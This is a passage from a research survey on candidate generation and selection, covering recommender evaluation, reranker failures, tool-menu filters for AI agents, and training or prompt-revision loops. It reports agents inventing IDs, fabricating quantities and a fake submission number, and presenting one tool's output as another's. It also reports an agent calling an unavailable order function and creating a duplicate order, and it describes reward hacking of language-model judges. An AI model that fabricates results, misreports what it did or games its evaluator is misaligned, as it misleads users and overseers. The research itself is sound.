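This becomes a problem when a team wants to replace a retriever that favors popular items with one that proposes rarer ones. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) studies how to make that decision from old logs. The standard method weights each logged recommendation by its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. If the old system showed a film 1% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each logged showing counts 50 times. If the old system never showed the film, the log contains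 no showings to weight. A model can still predict the film's value, but the prediction can't be checked against the log.

CASP penalizes this dependence on thin evidence. It computes the average squared weight, called the support burden, to which the film in the example contributes 0.5²/0.01 = 25. It then picks the combination of retriever and ranker with the highest

estimated value − λ × support burden,

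where λ sets how cautious the choice is.

Chapagain tested CASP on MovieLens, a collection of a million film ratings, with four retrievers and an artificial logging system. Selection by estimated value alone chose systems with an average value of 0.888 and a burden of about 660 million. CASP's choices had an estimated value of 0.831 and a burden of about 40. The first burden is so large mostly because about two thirds of the value-only recommendations had zero probability in the logging system, and the calculation replaced each zero with one billionth.

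CASP's choice depended mostly on its burden penalty. With λ = 0.05, a burden of 40 subtracts 2 points, while the value cannot exceed 1. The data also do not establish which recommendations viewers would have preferred. In the harder simulations, where the true values are known, CASP averaged 0.715 and value-only selection 0.718, so the penalty did not improve the average outcome.

Judging the retriever together with the ranker mattered much more. In a small example, choosing the retriever by its own score gave a value of 0.21, while every method that accounted for both stages reached 0.85.

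CASP does not supply the items the retriever misses either. On MovieLens, it gave 56% of the choices to the retriever for popular films and 1.3% to the retriever for rare ones. A platform can learn the value of withheld items only by showing some of them.

Another option is to score the whole catalog. *LRanker* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026) ranks 6.8 million products with a language model that compares precomputed representations, so no earlier stage can remove a good product. The paper does not compare this with a complete two-stage system. Scoring everything also exposes the selector to every item it misjudges, which has caused problems in document search.

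### When more documents make search worse

In document search, engineers often call the ranker a reranker, because it reorders the retriever's list. They usually expect a longer list to give better results but take more computation. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Drowning in Documents* with five rerankers, three retrievers and eight collections, using lists of up to 5,000 documents and measuring the share of relevant documents that reached the top ten.

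Jacob and colleagues found that reranking fewer than 100 documents usually helped. With larger pools, the results got worse, and many rerankers eventually performed worse than the retriever alone. A perfect selector kept improving on the same pools, so the rerankers caused the decline. A 2025 revision of the paper describes the decline as gradual.

One query was about how a molecule binds to two proteins. The retriever ranked a relevant paper first and a trial of exercise for older people 3,646th. The reranker moved the exercise trial up to third and the relevant paper down to 35th. Jacob and colleagues looked for such examples among queries where the larger pool had made the results worse, so the examples illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

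The retriever had flagged the exercise trial by ranking it thousands of places below the relevant paper. The blind spot is in the reranker, and the system discards the retriever's correct ranking. Even when such mistakes are rare, a larger pool contains more of them. If a reranker wildly overrates one irrelevant document in 500, a pool of 100 contains 0.2 such documents on average, while a pool of 5,000 contains ten, enough to fill the first page of results.

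Larger pools did keep helping on company documents retrieved with BM25, an older method that matches words. Retrievers that compare meaning were nearly twice as effective there. Reranking a short list from one of those would have been better than reranking a long list from BM25.

### Later evidence with small rerankers

In *BRIGHT+*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a small reranker, MiniLM, on questions that require reasoning. The table shows ranking quality averaged over seven subjects. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the first ten.

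| Retriever | Retriever alone | MiniLM, 10 candidates | MiniLM, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| BGE | 31.5 | 28.2 | 18.4 |
| GritLM | 41.3 | 33.8 | 17.9 |
| QWEN2 | 42.6 | 35.7 | 18.2 |

With 100 candidates, the choice of retriever hardly mattered, because MiniLM brought all four down to about the level of the weakest. The 100 candidates included each retriever's own top ten, so a perfect selector would have done at least as well as the retriever alone. (Chen and colleagues conclude that MiniLM made little difference with ten candidates. Their reranking table, however, repeats the MiniLM figures in the rows for no reranking. The first column here comes from their main results.)

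*SciRet* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar small reranker lowered the share of relevant results in the top five from 0.600 to 0.404 on scientific abstracts. But this test could not have shown an improvement, because for each of the 15 questions it counted only the first stage's own top three results as relevant. The first stage therefore got the highest possible score, three out of five, and reordering could only lower that score or leave it the same. The result shows that the reranker kept about two of those three documents in its top five, but not whether the documents it preferred were worse.

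The number of test queries can also affect whether a reranker appears to help. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), an off-the-shelf reranker seemed to add nothing to the retriever on 750 queries, but that conclusion did not hold on 2,580.

### Rerankers that improve on the retriever

Many recent rerankers do help. *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model than MiniLM, as the reranker. Ranking quality rose from about 33 to 40 as the candidate pool grew from 10 to 100 documents.

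*RidgeRank* (2026) combines scores from both stages, so the retriever's scores still affect the final ranking. On scanned documents, the retriever alone scored 60.9. One version of RidgeRank scored 63.7 with five candidates and 70.2 with 100. Another peaked at 71.1 with 20 candidates and scored 70.5 with 100. A small off-the-shelf reranker stayed within two points of the retriever's 60.9.

In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) compared 31 reranking systems on 35 test sets. When the systems read only the first 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of German documents about 8,400 tokens long, all 31 did worse than a good retriever. When they read up to 8,192 tokens, 23 of them did significantly better than a retriever that compares meaning. These selectors had failed because they were given too little of each document.

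Some rerankers also rely on the retriever's ordering more than their scores suggest. When Gruber shuffled the candidates in a set of scientific claims, one model's ranking quality fell from 0.525 to 0.180, while another's barely changed. Relying on the order does no harm in normal use, where the retriever has already sorted the list, but a reranker that does so cannot serve as an independent check on the retriever.

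Other studies found little or no benefit from larger pools. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), doubling the pool from 50 to 100 added only eight known relevant results, and the effect on the final ranking was too small to distinguish from zero. A larger pool can look worse than it is because some documents that move up may be relevant but unlabeled.

In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the benefit of giving the reranker more documents leveled off at 30 on one test and 40 on another, and sometimes declined beyond that. The paper suggests that input length is the cause, since this reranker reads all the documents at once.

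The best pool size also varies by query. In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) reranked up to 1,000 passages for each of 1,000 queries, using a language model to judge relevance. Results improved for some queries with every increase in pool size, but got worse for others. With a strong retriever called SPLADE, the best pool size averaged about 20. With perfect hindsight, choosing the best size for every query would have raised quality by more than 7%.

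### Training on near misses

Jacob and colleagues suggest that a reranker can handle difficult documents yet fail on an obviously irrelevant one because of how it is trained. It learns from relevant documents and from irrelevant ones, called negatives, which developers usually take from a retriever's top results. These negatives are near misses, such as a paper about the right protein that does not answer the question. The reranker learns to make fine distinctions, but it may never learn to reject an exercise trial in response to a question about proteins. Its score for such a document is then an extrapolation far outside its training data, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

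Compute limits encourage this choice. A reranker has to process the query again with every negative, so developers can use only a few. Jacob and colleagues cite one project that trained its retriever with 16,384 random negatives per batch and its reranker with only four. Training on near misses also remains standard. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026) takes three negatives for each relevant document from the top, the first quarter and the middle of a filtered list of retrieved documents, and skips the easier half.

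Some evidence suggests that the source of the negatives matters, but it is inconclusive. *RepBERT* (2020) reports that a reranker trained on BM25 results lost accuracy when it reranked documents from a different retriever. The two retrievers' results differed greatly, which the paper offers only as a speculative explanation. *Towards Robust Ranker for Text Retrieval* (2022) comes closer to a direct test, because its rankers were trained on different retrievers' negatives and then all reranked BM25 results. That design can show how training affects a ranker's performance on one retriever's candidates, but not how well the ranker handles documents thousands of places down the list.

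The source of a reranker's training negatives can also make little difference. In *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), a study of legal search, training with negatives from a retriever raised a reranker's score, which reflects how high the first relevant document ranks, from 0.66 to 0.80 on one collection. Negatives chosen another way gave a score of 0.79 there and did very slightly better on a second collection.

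Jacob and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a general language model not trained specifically for reranking, handled pools of up to 1,000 documents better. This fits their explanation, but the model also compared 20 documents at a time, while the other rerankers scored each document separately. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train the same reranker with and without random, off-topic negatives, then give both versions the same 5,000 documents.

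## Tool menus that limit what an agent can choose

AI agents that act for a user often have to search for tools as well as documents. A tool is a function that a language model can call, for example to look up a calendar entry or send an email. ToolRet, a collection for testing tool search, contains more than 44,000 tools. Showing an agent even a few hundred tools at every step can use many tokens. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, counted about 65,000 tokens in the tool catalog of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with roughly 450 tools.

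Developers add a filter that gives the agent a short menu of tools. The filter may search for tools whose descriptions resemble the request, apply rules about which tools can run, or learn from past requests labeled with the tools they needed. The filter is the candidate generator because it sets the pool, and the agent is the selector. The agent can't choose a tool that the filter leaves out, just as a selector can't choose a document that the retriever misses. An omission can do more damage here than in document search, because one tool often supplies information that the next one needs.

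### A menu without the first tool

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. The request includes the date, the description and the new time, but not the appointment's calendar ID. The assistant needs a search tool to find the ID, then an update tool to change the time.

Now suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a similarity search returns five tools: update an event, create an event, read an event, delete an event and check availability. All five concern appointments, but none can find the ID. The agent then has three main options:

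1. It can call the update tool with an invented ID, which will either fail or move a different appointment.
2. It can create a new appointment at 4 p.m. and report success, leaving the old one in the calendar.
3. It can tell the user that it has no way to find the appointment.

The third option is the best choice, but it doesn't move the appointment, and even a perfect selector could do no better with this menu. The filter also doesn't flag the tool for creating events as an error, because it measures only resemblance to the request, which gives it no basis for ranking that tool below the right one.

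### Filtering by what each tool needs and produces

Babu and Iyer propose a filter that uses a short contract for each tool, listing the information the tool requires and produces. The filter looks for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the information the agent has to what the user wants, and shows only the first tool in that sequence. For the dentist appointment, it shows the search tool, then the update tool once the agent has the ID.

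One study compared six kinds of menu on 102 simulated tasks involving calendars, email and files, using 100 tools and four language models. Its keyword filters picked the tools whose names, descriptions and contracts shared the most words with the task.

| Menu | Tools shown per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Best 5 keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
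| Best 10 keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Tools whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Every tool in the shortest sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Next tool in the shortest sequence | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The full list always contained the right tool, so a missing tool cannot explain why 17% of tasks failed with that list. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks with the full list and 94% with the single-tool menu. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite completed every task with the full list, so a short menu mainly helped them by reducing wrong calls and cost.

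The menu of tools with available inputs also always contained the right tool, because the next tool in a correct sequence has its inputs ready. Agents still completed fewer tasks with this menu than with the full list. Babu and Iyer point out that a tool can be ready to run without advancing the task, but the full list contained the same unhelpful tools. Perhaps hiding the later tools made it harder for agents to see why the right first step was useful.

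An agent given a keyword menu could fail because the menu lacked the right tool or because the agent chose badly. Babu and Iyer do not separate these causes, though they could have by counting how often each menu contained the correct next tool.

Doubling the keyword menu from five tools to ten improved the results, which show no sign of overoptimization. Premature actions, such as sending or deleting something too early, rose from 0.03 to 0.06 per task but were back at 0.03 with all 100 tools. But this comparison is a weak test of selection pressure because it doesn't track any particular wrong tool as the menu grows.

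When the menu holds a single tool, the filter selects the tool instead of the agent. The filter's 99% success depends on accurate contracts for simulated tools that always behave as expected. The benchmark also accepts only one correct sequence per task when it counts wrong calls, which favors a filter built to find that sequence.

Writing contracts by hand would be slow for thousands of tools. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models write them from documentation and records of earlier calls. Agents completed 98% of tasks with these contracts and 99% with the originals. The records came mostly from successful runs of the benchmark's correct sequences, so contracts for a new tool with no such history may be less reliable.

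An error in a contract can hide the tool the agent needs next, a problem Babu and Iyer call over-filtering. If the menu has only one tool, the agent then has no other to try. Babu and Iyer suggest adding a few backup tools when a call fails or the filter's confidence is low.

### Finding every tool a request needs

Zhang measured how often filters find all the tools a request needs. Completeness at 16, for example, is the share of requests for which the filter's top 16 tools include every required one. Zhang tested the filters on 345 AppWorld requests, which typically need six tools each, and on 103 tasks from MCP-Bench, which has 257 tools from real services.

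| How the filter finds tools | Complete menus, AppWorld | Complete menus, MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words (BM25) | 0% | 12.6% |
| Matching meaning (e5) | 6.4% | 33.0% |
| Splitting the request into parts, then matching meaning | 3.5% | 35.9% |
| Following links between tools (Graph-of-Skills) | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Browsing the catalog with a language model (AnyTool) | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| Learning from labeled requests (COLT) | 32.8% | 58.3% |

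The more tools a request needs, the more likely a filter is to miss at least one. If a request needed six tools and a filter had an independent 70% chance of finding each, it would find all six only 12% of the time. COLT found 70% of the required AppWorld tools on average, but 33% of its menus were complete, rather than 12%, because its misses were concentrated in the harder requests.

Of the two best methods, COLT needed 90 labeled requests from AppWorld for training. AnyTool needed no training, but it typically made 31 calls to a language model and took about five minutes to build one menu. All the language-model steps used DeepSeek-V3.2, and the meaning-based searches used fairly small models, so stronger models might do better.

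The methods also missed different tools. Of the AppWorld tools missing from COLT's menus, 58% ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer menu would have included many of them. AnyTool produced 241 incomplete menus, 162 of them mainly because it found the tool that the request named but not the tools that supplied that tool's inputs, as in the dentist example.

Zhang then tested whether these gaps affected an agent by having it attempt 60 AppWorld tasks twice, once with COLT's top 16 tools and once with exactly the tools each task required.

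| Menu | Successes when COLT's menu was complete (21 tasks) | Successes when COLT's menu was incomplete (39 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| COLT's top 16 tools | 21 | 2 |
| Exactly the required tools | 20 | 26 |

On the 39 tasks with incomplete menus, changing the generator while keeping the selector fixed raised successes from 2 to 26. The other 13 tasks failed even with the required tools, so missing candidates were not the only problem. On the 21 tasks with complete menus, the extra tools did no harm.

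With COLT's menus, the agent also tried to use a tool outside its menu in 30 of the 60 runs, compared with 8 runs when it had the required tools.

### What agents do when the tool is missing

A missing tool is less harmful if the agent tells the user about it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version lacked a necessary tool. To get a pair right, an agent had to do the task when it could and explicitly decline or ask for guidance when it could not. The table shows nine of the 17 models tested.

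| Model | Both versions right | Declined without the tool, among tasks it managed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 72.1% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% |

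Each rate is based on fewer than 40 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. Liu and colleagues tested eight reasons to decline, and missing tools were the easiest for models to handle. The average model got 67% of the missing-tool pairs right, compared with 28% of the pairs where the available evidence was contradictory.

Agents failed to decline in several ways. In one task, an agent had to check that relief supplies were available before requesting them, but the checking tool was missing. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, made up quantities of water and medical kits, and gave the user a fake submission number.

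In another task, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash could not open a student's financial-aid application. They used a different tool and presented its result as if it came from the application. In a third task, a model reported that it had no tool for counting words but completed the later steps anyway. Liu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate different failures, so the cases don't show how common each failure is.

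*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined a larger set of missing-tool tests from the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). These tests withhold a function for one turn of a conversation and restore it on the next. Across 116 turns with a function withheld, GPT-5.4 tried to change something, such as a file or an order, 25% of the time. The rate was 53% for gemma-4-E4B-it and between 41% and 47% for the other five models.

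Some of these 343 attempts were not errors, because the turn also asked for steps that did not depend on the missing function. Sixty attempts reached the intended result with other tools, which may be resourceful or may bypass a deliberate limit. Only five called the missing function itself.

Other models call missing functions far more often. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models on the same kind of test and counted how often each explicitly declined at any point in the conversation. They also examined 78 conversations in which xLAM-2-8b, a small model specialized in tool calling, never declined. It called the missing function in 92.3% of them.

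In one of these conversations, the user wanted to buy shares while the order function was unavailable. The model called the function anyway, with correct details. When the function became available on the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. In a different test, Qwen3-8B had no tool to refuel a car. It silently skipped the refueling and started the engine.

| Model | Explicitly declined | Passed the official test |
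|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.0% | 45.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 10.0% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.5% | 42.0% |

Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by their wording. They counted any message containing a tool call as a call, even if it also explained the problem, so a low rate of declining does not prove dishonesty.

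The two columns can diverge because the official score doesn't count what a model does on the turn with the missing function, except through any effects on later turns. A developer who chose models or prompts by this score could therefore favor agents that keep acting when a function they need is missing. When Liu and Han added an instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 percentage points, but its judgment of when to act did not detectably improve.

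Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a BFCL test that rewards models for declining irrelevant functions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.7% with the benchmark's original software and 77.7% with the paper's, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about 80% with both.

### Helping agents decline

Telling agents to be careful can help, but it makes some models too cautious. Liu and colleagues told agents to check that a request was clear and achievable with the available tools, and to decline or ask if it was not. Across all eight reasons to decline, the share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash got right rose from 40% to 63%. For Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, the share fell from 59% to 51% because the model declined too many tasks it could have done.

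Intervening at the wrong moment can also lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues intercepted the first suspicious call in a conversation and told the model to respond without using a tool. Models then declined more often when a function was missing, but overall accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, often because the interruption came on a turn when a tool call was correct. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons when the researchers instead replaced suspicious calls with a fixed refusal, and did so only on the turn with missing information or a missing function. A deployed system would not know in advance which turn that was.

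A menu filter cannot stop an agent from calling a tool that does not exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a filter evaluates only the tools it shows. A separate program has to check each call against the list of real tools and the inputs they accept.

A similar problem arises when the tool exists but returns nothing usable. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents may then invent a value or treat missing data as zero. The prompts that prevented this gave the model an explicit alternative to answering.

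### One unneeded tool can suppress an answer

The menu can also affect what an agent does when it needs no tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They then asked the questions again with one related but unnecessary tool available, such as one that looks up astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

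| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100% | 16.0% |

Llama often called the tool, even though the tool could not answer the question. Flash-Lite rarely called it, yet lost the most answers. It correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It could still have answered directly, but it behaved as if the menu listed everything it was allowed to do.

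The loss tended to be larger when the tool was meant for a task similar to the question. Models did worst on indefinite integrals when they had a tool for definite ones. An earlier successful tool call in the same conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 lost answers, but models then got 232 other questions wrong that they had answered correctly when the tool was merely available.

With the tool available, a one-sentence instruction about its scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%. The largest gain for any model was 45.6 points, but the instruction also reduced tool use on some questions that needed it. Two of the six models were unaffected even without the instruction, and all six date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may not have this problem.

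Zhang's agent, by contrast, did no worse when its complete menus contained extra tools. Its tasks required tools, whereas Paturi and colleagues asked questions that required none. Extra tools may do more harm when the agent should use none.

### Misleading tool descriptions

Tool descriptions can affect both stages, because a text-matching filter uses them to build the menu and the agent reads them when it chooses. A developer's misleading description could put an unsuitable tool on the menu and then make the agent more likely to pick it. Babu and Iyer included plausible but wrong tools in their tests, but neither they nor Zhang tested deliberate deception, so their results don't measure this effect.

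Contracts could limit the damage by keeping sending, deletion and payment tools off the menu until the task requires them. In Babu and Iyer's tests, the single-tool menu reduced premature actions from 0.03 per task to zero. But if the filter relies on contracts written by tool developers, the developer of a harmful tool can mislead it with a false contract as easily as with a false description. Records of what a tool did in earlier calls would be harder to falsify if someone other than its developer collected them.

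## Training and revision loops that keep the highest-scoring candidate

Many systems use winning candidates to shape the next round's candidates, unlike best-of-N, where one choice has no effect on the next. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a language model so that it writes more answers like the ones that scored well. In a revision loop, a system rewrites its own instructions or code, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better. In both cases, an error in a winning candidate can carry over into later rounds.

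Wahi points out that this widens the damage, because a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, while a misleading explanation that wins a single comparison may spoil only one.

Repeated selection from a small pool can also have the same effect as a single selection from a large one. Suppose a generator makes an error in 1% of its answers, the selector always ranks answers with that error first, and after each round the generator learns to produce answers in exactly the proportions in which they were selected. With only two candidates per round, the error appears in 2% of answers after one round, 28% after five and over 99.9% after ten, the same as if the selector had chosen once among 1,024 candidates from the original generator.

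This arithmetic only explains how existing errors become more common. Training could also teach a generator errors it never made before. Developers can find existing errors by sampling the generator before training, but they won't find the errors that training creates.

### Training on weak and strong tests

Code models often learn from test results. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of programs for each task, and every program that passes the tests gets a reward of 1. Training then makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, and it passes every time it appears, so the mistake does not average out as random grading errors would.

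Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect by training two versions of the same model on the same 250 MBPP exercises, with the same random seeds and amount of computation. Rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, in one version and from the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task, in the other. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, then repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang also used the extra tests to measure true value on 292 tasks held out from training.

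Zhang preregistered the main questions, fixing the analysis in writing before the data existed, and labeled the other findings exploratory. Results in the table are for the Qwen model unless otherwise noted.

| Finding | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of strong tests on new tasks | 0.20 points (95% upper limit 0.75) | Preregistered |
| Share of rewarded programs that fail the extra tests, early and late in training | 14.5% and 15.2% | Preregistered |
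| The same share on tasks flagged as weakly tested before training, and on all others | 45.9% and 2.1% | Preregistered |
| Share of these failing programs that an audit confirmed as wrong | 47.6% | Exploratory |
| Recurring errors already present in untrained models at or above the trained rate (all three models) | 9 of 11 | Exploratory |
| Growth in the share of groups where only false positives pass, over 800 steps (deepseek-coder and Llama) | None detected | Preregistered |

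The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but made almost no difference on new tasks. Both versions did better than the untrained model, so the small gap between them does not come from two failed training runs.

Only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. Others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an invalid input or ran out of time. Zhang revised the audit's rules several times, which lowered the figure from 69% to 48%. The shares for the other two models were 45% and 63%.

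### Selecting errors or teaching them

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models were already making. To check this, Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models on tasks where the same wrong output kept earning rewards. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, that output was at least as common before training as after in 9 of 11 cases. Other ways of averaging the models gave counts of 7 or 10.

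This comparison covers only incorrect programs that passed the weak tests. It shows that these kinds of error existed before training, but not whether training changed how often they occurred. The evidence on frequency is the share of false positives among rewarded programs, which stayed flat for Qwen and Llama and fell slightly for deepseek-coder.

Equal rewards may explain why the share stayed flat. If a group contains both correct and wrong programs that pass, training favors both equally, so the reward creates no pressure to change their ratio. The same ratio limits how much resampling can help. Training can favor wrong programs over correct ones only when no correct program in the group passes, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program.

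The training also did not converge on a single wrong program. For the error that earned the most rewards, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

Longer runs might still have shown a rise in the share of groups where only false positives passed, so Zhang preregistered 12 new runs of 800 steps with the two other models. None showed a clear rise. The result is fairly strong for deepseek-coder, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. All the models were small and the tasks short, so larger models on longer tasks could behave differently.

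The one sign of harm to ability was an exploratory finding on 47 new tasks with weak original tests, where the Qwen models trained on strong tests finished 1.6 points ahead. The difference was reversed for deepseek-coder.

Developers can find where most false positives will occur before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted the false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

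### When a shortcut takes over

In other training runs, an error became the usual output. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept, such as a bare claim to be correct.

The untrained model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three training runs from a model without added shortcuts showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model briefly on data that included the shortcuts, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. One of the shortcuts then took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

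One study found that the first shortcut to take hold depended on both the generator and the judge. A shortcut's exposure is the rate at which the generator produces it times the rate at which the judge accepts it. Suppose one shortcut appears in 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another appears in 4% and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the first is rewarded about 1.5 times per step and the second about 3.1 times, so the second should spread first even though its acceptance rate is half as high.

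In all 12 runs where a shortcut took hold, the one with the highest exposure did so first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first shortcut in only six of those runs. Runs with the same judge started from differently prepared models, so this is direct evidence that changing the generator changes which error takes hold first. In six further runs with two added shortcuts, exposure again predicted the first shortcut every time.

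Difficulty matters because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. If one answer in eight earns a reward, its advantage over the group is 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for each rewarded answer if four do. On hard problems, an accepted shortcut is often one of the few rewarded answers, so it has a larger effect on training.

Lyu and colleagues' shortcuts may have spread where Zhang's wrong programs did not because the same empty answer can earn rewards on every problem, while a wrong program usually works on only one task. The shortcuts were also much more common than they would naturally be, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, though less than 4% in the six further runs.

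Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one shortcut in four repeated runs, but another shortcut still took hold in every run.

### Self-play with and without training

In self-play, a model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model wrote four answers per question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. It then trained to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made the model answer without extended reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

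Zhou also tried best-of-N without training. A smaller Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself, while hidden tests measured their true value.

| Procedure | Accepted by the judge | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, before training | 72% | 21% |
| Self-play, after training | 94% | 20% |
| Programs, one candidate | 47% | 27% |
| Programs, best of 16 | 88% | 29% |

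Selection alone therefore produced the same pattern, in which the judge's approval rises while accuracy barely changes. Zhang cites this result as support for selection over learning.

Zhou's self-play results complicate that reading, because training also made the model's wrong answers more convincing. The original judge accepted 65% of them before training and about 90% after. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them. Perhaps the model already wrote some convincing wrong answers and training made them more common. Zhou did not test this by sampling the untrained model many times on the same questions, and the best-of-N test used programming instead of school mathematics.

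Rewarding the judge's approval appears to cause the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's error did not grow. With a Gemma model, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. When the Qwen3 model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the final gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 points.

Making the judge write its own answer before assessing the candidate cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse.

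### A prompt that learned the judge's vocabulary

Revision loops can exploit a judge without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production, mostly to review contracts. A language model proposed changes to a prompt, and the system kept those that improved the results.

In one case, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The loop added a fixed preamble filled with terms the judge favored to every explanation. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

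These loops differ from best-of-N because the generator can respond to the selector's earlier verdicts. An optimizer that is told which explanations failed can search for wording that the judge will accept, so the error may first appear in a later round.

Wrong labels caused lasting damage in another case. A data-processing fault had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the system correctly reported the omission, the loop counted the report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt, whereas a perfect selector would have kept them.

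Wahi then added fixed checks that could overrule the language-model reviewer, and the system undid changes that lowered the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The evidence comes from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

The choice of judge can also affect how well a revised prompt transfers. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts tuned with strict judges fitted those judges too closely, while prompts tuned with lenient judges worked more broadly.

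One advantage of prompts over model weights is that people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll found that optimized prompts contained plain-language descriptions of the tricks that raised their scores, so a developer could delete those passages.

### How noise admits harmful revisions

A loop can accept a bad change even when its selector has no consistent bias. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. The first rewrite of a crude instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements.

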